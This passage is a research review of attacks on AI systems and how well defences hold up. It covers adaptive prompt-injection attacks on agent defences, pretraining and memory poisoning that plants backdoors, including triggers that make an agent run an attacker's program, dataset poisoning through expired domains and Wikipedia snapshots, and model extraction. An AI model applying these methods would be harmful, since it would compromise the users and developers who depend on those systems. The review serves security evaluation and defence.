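Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge.

On 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans together succeeded 100%. This comparison favors the humans because it combines the results of up to several hundred people but counts only one run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

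The human success rate is very different when measured per submission. In the one scenario that tested MELON, 11.1% of submissions worked against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro (with extended reasoning), and 0.4% worked with MELON. By that measure MELON helped a great deal, but someone still got through eventually. In other scenarios, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence being tested than without it, perhaps because different people tried the two versions.

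### What the re-test leaves open

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they gave their attackers generous computing power and feedback. The search used the detectors' confidence scores. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the target model's probabilities for particular words, which an outsider may not be able to see. One working attack refutes a claim that a defence is secure, however much effort it took, but the measured success rates are a poor estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

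The researchers chose attacks and benchmarks to suit each defence, so the results are not comparable across all 12. They also tested the defences mostly one at a time, but a deployed system may use several. The MetaSecAlign results give some idea of the effect of combining defences. The search attack succeeded in 64% of scenarios when PIGuard was added to MetaSecAlign, and in 61% when PIGuard was used on the same Llama model without the extra training. The median number of queries roughly doubled, from 45 to 93, so the second layer slowed the attacker but did not stop more attacks.

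The re-test left out CaMeL and other designs that fix the agent's plan in advance, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such designs on tasks whose steps depend on the data. Five of these researchers, including Carlini, Shumailov and Tramèr, also helped design CaMeL, which is a reason for an independent group to run that test.

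### Scoring errors

Researchers often use a language model or a safety classifier to judge whether an attack has worked, since nobody can read every output. Adversarial text can also mislead the judge, so an attacker that optimises the judge's score may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. In an early version of the test on StruQ, the attacking model could choose both the phrase that the target had to produce and the text around it. It found that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it, which produced a high score without testing StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

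AgentDojo uses a fixed program to check whether the agent has carried out the attacker's goal. In the contest this check sometimes failed, so human judges ruled on appeals. The Protect AI detector wrongly classified as attacks some of the secrets that the attacker was supposed to steal and removed them, which made those goals impossible. Nasr and colleagues excluded these cases. Including them would have made the detector look more robust than it was.

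### Adaptive tests in 2026

Adaptive testing of injection defences began before the 12-defence paper. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. *Beyond Pattern Matching* itself proposes combining detectors that work on unrelated principles, on the theory that an attacker will find it harder to evade them all at once.

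*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retests seven of the 12 defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences with the best static results, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The pattern is the same but the rates are lower, which is unsurprising given the different model and attacks. The paper also promotes a rival defence, so its authors had some interest in seeing the others fail.

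Researchers who propose new defences now often test them with an adaptive attack of their own. *MINE* (2026) reports a test of a filter that removes passages irrelevant to the user's question. The attacker knew exactly how the filter worked and planted two passages on the document's topic, one near each end of the document, to have two chances of getting past the filter. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another. This is a better test than an old list of injections, but it applied a single attack design across a dataset and did not use failed attempts to search for stronger attacks.

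Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which sits outside the model and checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task goes on, so the researchers tried to get this model to permit the malicious action by disguising it as a routine step. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with Progent under the standard attack and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack was a weak test because it succeeded less often than the standard one. They suspect that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent ignored it more often. They used one weak model and one handmade attack, and their company builds tools of this type. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

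*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more persistent attacker, an agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from a model under nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. The attacks weren't independent, because each round built on the last, so the result can't be used to put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, as it could if they were. A new strategy could still cause a leak. Code that looks for a known secret is also much easier to write than code that recognises an email the user didn't want to send.

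Adaptive attacks can become out of date. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one adaptive attacker with publicly available code had very little success even on an earlier generation of models. The group, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker from teams of agents. Each team starts with a suggested strategy, and the agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts. All the models tested were markedly less resistant to better attacking models, and even the most robust was not safe from the strongest attackers. Kimi K3 and other models with public weights did especially badly.

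Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool the attacker intended with almost exactly the intended details, which avoided using a model as judge. The attacker's goal was usually harmless, such as making an agent that books tutoring sessions record a health reading. This isolates whether the model obeys instructions in its data, but a model might well be more careful about a harmful action. They respond that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, as when someone lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. They also tested the Gemini models with the protections outside the model switched off, so their results apply to the models and not to the products that contain them.

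### Attackers who cannot rehearse

Unlike the attackers above, who could all try again after a failure, the attacker in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gets only one chance. One of the paper's examples is a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the model but can't query it and doesn't know its training data or exact categories. Such an attacker has to prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

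In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of image classifiers, a victim and a substitute, and varied how many classes and training images they shared. They then altered images to fool the substitute, showed them to the victim, and measured the attack's success as the fall in the victim's accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class dataset, success was 35% when the models shared half their classes and, within those classes, 75% of the training images. This was higher than for any neighbouring combination of class and image overlap.

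*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) summarises this work as a success rate of 33% or lower, against 100% for an attacker with full knowledge. This slightly oversimplifies the results, because the 35% result is above that range and a fall in accuracy is not the share of attacks that work. If accuracy drops from 70% to 35%, the attack has succeeded on half the images that the victim used to classify correctly. However, the attacker in these experiments had some unrealistic advantages. The substitute had the same architecture as the victim, and ε was 0.3, roughly ten times the usual limit if colour values run from 0 to 1.

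The attacker also had trouble predicting whether an attack would succeed. Sharing more training data with the victim was associated with more success on one dataset and less on another, and results varied widely between runs when the models had few classes in common. Richards and colleagues partly solved this by randomly hiding some of the substitute's classes while computing the attack. Success then depended much less on the number of shared classes, which gives both sides a usable lower bound on the attack's success. Adversarial training, normally the best defence for image classifiers, lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points when the two models shared few classes.

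These results are compatible with the high rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*, even apart from the difference between pictures and text, because Richards and colleagues tested one blind attempt, while Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker hundreds of attempts and showed the outcome of each. Feedback seems to matter more than knowledge of the defense. The search got past MELON on the Llama model 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details of it.

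Raff and colleagues argue that attacks requiring full knowledge are mostly impractical, because anyone with that much access has easier options, such as changing a medical record instead of altering the scan. But they consider evasion through ordinary queries realistic, and searching for a working attack requires little more than that. Whether an attacker can rehearse therefore depends on the deployed system. The patient in the hospital can't, but someone who wants to hijack an email assistant may be able to open an account, practise on it until an injection works and then send the victim a single message. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card to sign up and retraining the model every few months, so that prepared attacks stop working. Those measures would hinder a long campaign, but an attacker who needs only a few dozen queries could finish in an afternoon.

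## Experiments on poisoned data and copied models

Poisoning a model or copying one takes several steps. For poisoning, an attacker has to get text into the training data, the model has to learn the unwanted behaviour from it, the behaviour has to survive any later training, and something has to trigger it. Most experiments test one or two of these steps and assume the rest, so an attack with a high success rate in the laboratory may still have a low chance of succeeding overall.

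### How a model learns a backdoor

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding documents that pair a trigger with an unwanted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. Only the trigger signalled that gibberish was coming, so a model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears in its prompt, then produces gibberish. Standard tests will probably miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

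The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

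The researchers measured the attack's success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on.

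The researchers chose gibberish output, which is more a nuisance than a danger, because they could measure it without further training. They also poisoned a partly trained model so that it switched from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

The researchers tested only one dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests. They planted it during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But fine-tuning data is usually private, so an attacker would need access to it, perhaps through a contractor who supplies examples.

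Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that getting chosen text into the data at all is a bigger problem for attackers than the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The researchers bypassed this problem by inserting the documents directly.

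### Reaching the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied how an attacker could get altered images into a training dataset. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

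To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. Separately, they swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers never poisoned anyone else's data. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the method but found none.

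An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the site, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even after it is removed from the live page. The snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given page and edit the page shortly beforehand. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and reversions to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. The team made no edits, and they expect that editing limits and account bans would keep a real attacker below these figures.

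After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets' maintainers added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change whenever an image file changes. The most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. One reason may be that checking hashes discards many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who insisted on a match would discard more than 60% of the available images. Websites often resize and re-encode images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. The researchers also told Wikimedia about the snapshot problem and suggested copying articles in random order or waiting a day for editors to revert malicious changes before releasing a snapshot.

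Text from the wider web goes through several filters before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get through them. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. Working on saved copies, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones. The conversion to plain text preserved 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The three figures multiply to

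0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, including those with no comment section, to get 250 into the training data. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 comments, if no moderator or spam filter removed any.

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose documents were mostly gibberish and much longer than a typical comment. That target may be wrong for short, natural-looking comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test, this rewriting removed the gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The study involved no posts on real websites, whereas *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces the output of poisoning tools that people already run.

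### What survives later training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The biased text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but by less than 3 points afterwards. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

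In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more dangerous behaviour lasted much better. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent enter a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which the trigger led to this command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact in what looked like ordinary technical notes, and these worked far better.

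One trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once. When the technical notes made up 0.1% of the data, this happened on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on 10.5% of prompts, which could mean as few as one success in 300 attempts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean models.

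The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about whether larger models retain poisoned behaviour better, possibly because they tested different behaviours. Clean training data contains plenty of other text about Citroën and Renault, but nothing that contradicts a made-up rule about a folder path. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that later training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has already learned.

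Their main result used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, which is far more than 250. They also tried smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger. The command appeared on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the drop with more poison suggests that both are mostly noise, although the agents never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Hu and colleagues credit the 250-document study with showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this. So there is evidence that a few hundred documents can make a pretrained model write gibberish, and that several hundred thousand can make a small agent run an attacker's program. It is still unknown whether a few hundred could also make an agent run such a program.

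Hu and colleagues tested in one experiment whether a model learns poisoned behaviour, whether that behaviour survives, and whether it activates. But like Souly's team, they placed the poison in the data themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get half a million documents past a developer's filters. As a defence, Hu's team recommends checking an agent's commands before running them, which works whatever the trigger is.

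### Poisoned documents and memories

An attacker can poison the documents that a system searches before answering, without interfering with its training. To work, a poisoned passage has to rank among the best matches for the user's question and then change the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack whose passages are designed to do both.

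*Divide and Doubt* (2026) follows the same test procedure. The researchers plant passages in a collection of either 2.7 million or 5.2 million Wikipedia passages, ask the target questions, and count a success only if the answer contains the attacker's false claim and leaves out the truth. The test measures whether a few planted passages among millions can change the answer. It assumes that the attacker can write to the collection and knows roughly what users will ask. Both assumptions are plausible for a public wiki but much less so for a law firm's private files.

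An agent with long-term memory saves notes after a session and looks up those that seem relevant in later sessions. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack on this memory into writing, retrieval and use. Suppose a web page contains a false claim that a shopping assistant's user prefers a certain shop. For the attack to work, the assistant has to save the claim, find it again when the user wants to buy something, and act on it. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 20% and 50%, the whole attack would work 5% of the time, and a test that measured only writing would overstate its success rate tenfold.

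*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the attacker could only send the agent requests, like any other user. The requests contained plausible but misleading reasoning for the agent to save in its memory. The attack planted its records more than 95% of the time, and on most datasets it achieved its goal more than 70% of the time. Filters that look for harmful text did not help, because each request looked harmless. However, the experiment's conditions were largely idealised, according to the 2026 paper. This type of attack can harm other people only if they use an agent that shares one memory between them and the attacker, as a company assistant might.

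In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker needs no account, because the agent picks up the poison from a document, message or service it reads. Memory systems that keep only important information make this harder because, as *MemPoison* (2026) explains, they often drop a crudely planted instruction or save the trigger and the instruction as separate notes. But selective memory also has a drawback. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents perform better on long tasks when they save and retrieve notes freely, although this also gives attackers more openings. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover these openings.

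### Training a copy

The simplest form of extraction trains a copy on the original's answers. If f is the original and f̂ the copy, the attacker tries to minimise

E[D(f(x), f̂(x))]

D measures how much the two outputs differ, and E is the average over the inputs x that the attacker cares about. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the attacker's main constraint as a limit on the number of queries.

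*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports copying two commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers that a search engine can compare with others. The outputs cost an estimated $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's, and the whole project cost under $300. The experiment included both collecting the outputs and training the copies, but assumed that neither company would step in. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of copying a chatbot, because a list of numbers gives the copy far more to learn from than a written reply does, and a chatbot has to handle a much wider range of tasks.

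A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a copy of a medical model using only the original's answers to harmless questions, and the copy lacked much of the original's safety behaviour. An attacker with such a copy might not need to jailbreak the original.

Earlier tests gave attackers different budgets and different access, so it is hard to say which defences work. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common benchmark of six attacks and ten defences in which the attacker sees only text. It includes adaptive attackers who paraphrase the model's answers, or translate them into another language and back, before training on them.

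A provider could also look for customers who seem to be copying its model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query may look innocent while the pattern over many queries reveals the copying. *Caliber* (2026) warns that detection is harder when a copier's traffic resembles a legitimate heavy user's, as it can in both volume and content.

### Recovering parameters through an interface

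Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the weights of commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways.

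This leaves a pattern that an outsider can detect. The attacker collects the full list of scores for more than h different prompts and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to count the independent directions in them. On an open model with h = 2,048, the count rose with each new prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048. The same calculation also gives W, but multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

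Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The attacker could work through the whole vocabulary by raising the scores of four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fixed fifth. OpenAI's ada model had a hidden dimension (h) of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At four tokens per query, 1,024 prompts would take about 13 million queries, which fits the reported total of under 20 million.

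| OpenAI model | Queries to find h | Cost | Queries to recover the last layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Under 2 million | $1 | Under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | Under 4 million | $2 | Under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Under 40 million | $200 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Under 40 million | $800 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

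OpenAI confirmed that the recovered sizes were exactly right. The researchers chose not to extract the last layers of the gpt-3.5 models, so the costs of doing so are estimates.

The experiment tested the complete technical attack on products in use, which is rare in this field. But OpenAI had given permission, so the experiment did not test whether the company would have noticed and blocked a stranger sending millions of unusual queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested defence was to stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much.

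Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer alone. Someone who wants a working rival model would still do better to train one on the original model's answers.

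## Testing when the environment changes

Most laboratory experiments test a model once, on data collected at about the same time as its training data. A deployed model keeps running for months or years while its inputs change, attackers learn, and developers replace parts of the system around it. Testers can estimate the effect of time before release by training a model on older data and testing it on data collected later, but they have to keep testing after release.

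### Training on the past, testing on the future

Malware researchers were among the first to measure how much the usual tests hide. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and re-tested two well-known detectors. Drebin looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines precision P (the share of alerts that are right) and recall R (the share of malware caught):

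F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Testers at the time commonly used cross-validation. The tester shuffles the apps, splits them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats until each part has been the test set. Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 with this method. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32, respectively.

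Shuffling puts information from the future into the training set because malware comes in families of many variants of one program. A shuffled training set is likely to contain at least one member of every family in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise variants of programs in its training data. In use, it has to detect families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

A second leak occurs when the harmless apps and the malware come from different years. A detector can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by spotting functions that Android added later. With mismatched years, MaMaDroid scored 0.65, about twice its realistic score.

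Too much malware in the test set can hide a detector's decline over time. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 under cross-validation and 0.96 in the time-ordered test. But a detector that flagged every app in such a test would score 0.95. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test: all training examples must predate all test examples, harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

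To summarise performance over time, they compute a score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT (area under time). If f₁ to f_N are the scores for N months,

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, the same as a steady 0.7, so the monthly curve should accompany the AUT. A third detector, based on deep learning, scored about the same as Drebin in cross-validation. Over 24 months it had an AUT of 0.64 against Drebin's 0.58, but Drebin did better for the first few months, so someone who planned to retrain often might reasonably choose Drebin.

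The size of the drop depends on the type of malware. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), who extended the study to 259,230 apps over five years, found less pronounced drift in Windows malware and malicious PDF files. A time-ordered test also includes only past attacks, made when attackers were adapting to other detectors. *TIF* (2025) distinguishes natural drift, in which malware changes without its developers knowing how the detector works, from adversarial drift, in which they target the detector. It addresses only natural drift.

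McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured both on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Seven detectors had an average F1 of 0.80 in the first month after training, but only 0.27 over three years. The researchers then attacked the detectors with a program that disguises malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps, which leaves the malicious part working. The program was trained on a substitute detector, received only the real one's verdicts, and had 20 tries per app. Among malware that all seven detectors caught undisguised, the attack succeeded on 70.0% of apps from the detector's training year, 78.7% of those from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. An ageing detector therefore misses more ordinary malware, and the malware it still catches is easier to disguise.

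### Grading the conditions

Time-ordered tests need dated records, and there may be hardly any for rare conditions. A company testing a road-sign classifier for use in blizzards may have thousands of clear photographs and three snowy ones. Testers can instead take images with known labels, add noise, blur, snow or a simulated sensor fault at increasing severity, and plot accuracy against severity. Owotogbe and colleagues describe such a test as a check on a specific claim, for example that a classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy under noise of a stated strength. Setting the minimum before the test stops anyone from choosing it to fit the result.

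*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses CURE-TSR, a dataset of road signs under conditions such as snow, rain, blur and a dirty lens, each at several levels of severity. Robey trains a second network to imitate a natural change such as snowfall, and uses it to alter the classifier's training images. In his out-of-distribution test, the classifier is trained on mild conditions and tested on severe ones, because light snow is easier to photograph than a blizzard. Training on all the levels would show the classifier the severe conditions before the test, much as shuffling data collected over time puts later examples in the training set.

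A curve of accuracy against severity gives a failure rate only when combined with how often each level occurs. Suppose a classifier reads 98% of signs correctly in clear weather, 90% in light snow and 60% in heavy snow. In a town where those conditions hold 95%, 4% and 1% of the time, it reads about 97% of signs correctly. In a town where they hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, it reads about 92% correctly, so the same model has roughly three times the error rate.

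Graded test suites usually test one condition at a time, while a real camera may face snow, dusk and a dirty lens together. Simulated snow may also lack whatever makes real snow difficult. Attackers, moreover, don't choose conditions at random. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average results improved with better defences, but against the worst of the 180 combinations, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri also notes that new attacks can reverse a ranking based on a fixed set of attacks.

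### Retesting language models after each change

The developer of a system built on a language model may switch to a new model, reword the system's instructions, add a tool, loosen a filter or update the documents it searches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event, and testing each update to a document index for poisoning and for errors in who may read which documents. Even a small change can matter a great deal, such as adding an email tool to an assistant that could previously only write text.

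Software developers have long used regression testing, rerunning a saved set of tests after every change to find anything that has stopped working. For a language model, the set needs ordinary tasks, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and known attacks. Each test also needs to be run several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If an attack works one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and ten runs still have an 11% chance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) says that evaluation choices other than the attacks can change the score, so a new judge or scoring rule can make it look as if the system has changed.

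Attacks saved from one version of a model are a poor guide to how a new version will hold up. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed the attacks collected from each generation on the other three. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model found the reply harmful and not a refusal. The search succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Replayed attacks succeeded between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time.

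A fresh search for attacks showed that Gemma 3 was considerably easier to attack than Gemma 2. A developer who only replayed the attacks found for Gemma 2 would have seen the success rate fall from 19% to less than 7%, which would have looked like a large improvement.

Mitra's rates are rough estimates. He ran the search only three times per model, too few to establish statistical significance, and the models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters across the comparison. A larger judge model confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies that the first had labeled harmful. The rates depend even more on how success is defined. An earlier version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made the success rates for replayed attacks 6 to 16 times as high.

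In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used two attacks to compare three of Anthropic's models on the same 7,826 harmful requests. One attack searched through many rewordings, using the target's replies as feedback, and the other made a single attempt to persuade the target. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models voted that it was.

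| Model | Search succeeds | One persuasive attempt succeeds | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst, but Franco also used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two. The persuasive attack gets one attempt and no feedback, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes. Some of the jump from 0.42% to 7.63% may therefore come from better writing by the newer attacking model. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A regression suite of such disguises would have found almost no failures in either model.

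Other evidence also shows that newer models aren't reliably more robust. *PandaGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models can be less resistant to jailbreaks than the older Qwen2.5. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between how often model-written code works and how often it is secure. It finds that in three model families the gap widened at a middle version and later narrowed, which a comparison of only the first and latest versions would have missed.

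Searching for new attacks on every version by hand takes a lot of work, so developers can automate it. In continuous automated red teaming, an attacking model runs against each new version, or every night against the current one, and stores successful attacks as starting points for later searches. Talluri cites AutoRedTeamer, a pair of agents with such a memory, which reportedly raised attack success by 20% and cut costs by 46%. As in Franco's comparison, a rising success rate can mean either that the target has got weaker or that the attacker has got stronger. Running an old, unchanged attacker alongside the latest one would help to show which has changed, though the old attacker will gradually stop finding anything.

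### Watching a system in use

The main obstacle to testing a live system is that nobody yet knows the right answers for new inputs. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer reads a statement weeks later. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. Human reviewers can supply answers sooner, but there are few of them. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store, while an average company can review 80.

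Input-drift alarms don't need the correct labels for new inputs. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied two of these alarms. One, CADE, maps each app to a point in a space where similar apps lie close together, and finds the centre of the harmless training apps and the centre of the malicious ones. It then compares a new app's distance from each centre with the typical distance for that class. Apps unusually far from both centres get high scores, and the highest-scoring apps go to a human reviewer.

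Such an alarm will go off for harmless reasons, such as a new version of Android, and it can miss concept drift. But it makes an attacker's job harder, since malware now has to fool the classifier without triggering the alarm. Yang and colleagues found cases where an attack that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the alarm.

Because an alarm picks out unusual cases, the errors among them are a poor guide to the overall error rate. For that, reviewers need a random sample. Suppose a system's long-run error rate is 5%, and this month reviewers find errors in 70 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, or 7%. If the true rate were still 5%, the standard error of the sample would be

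√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

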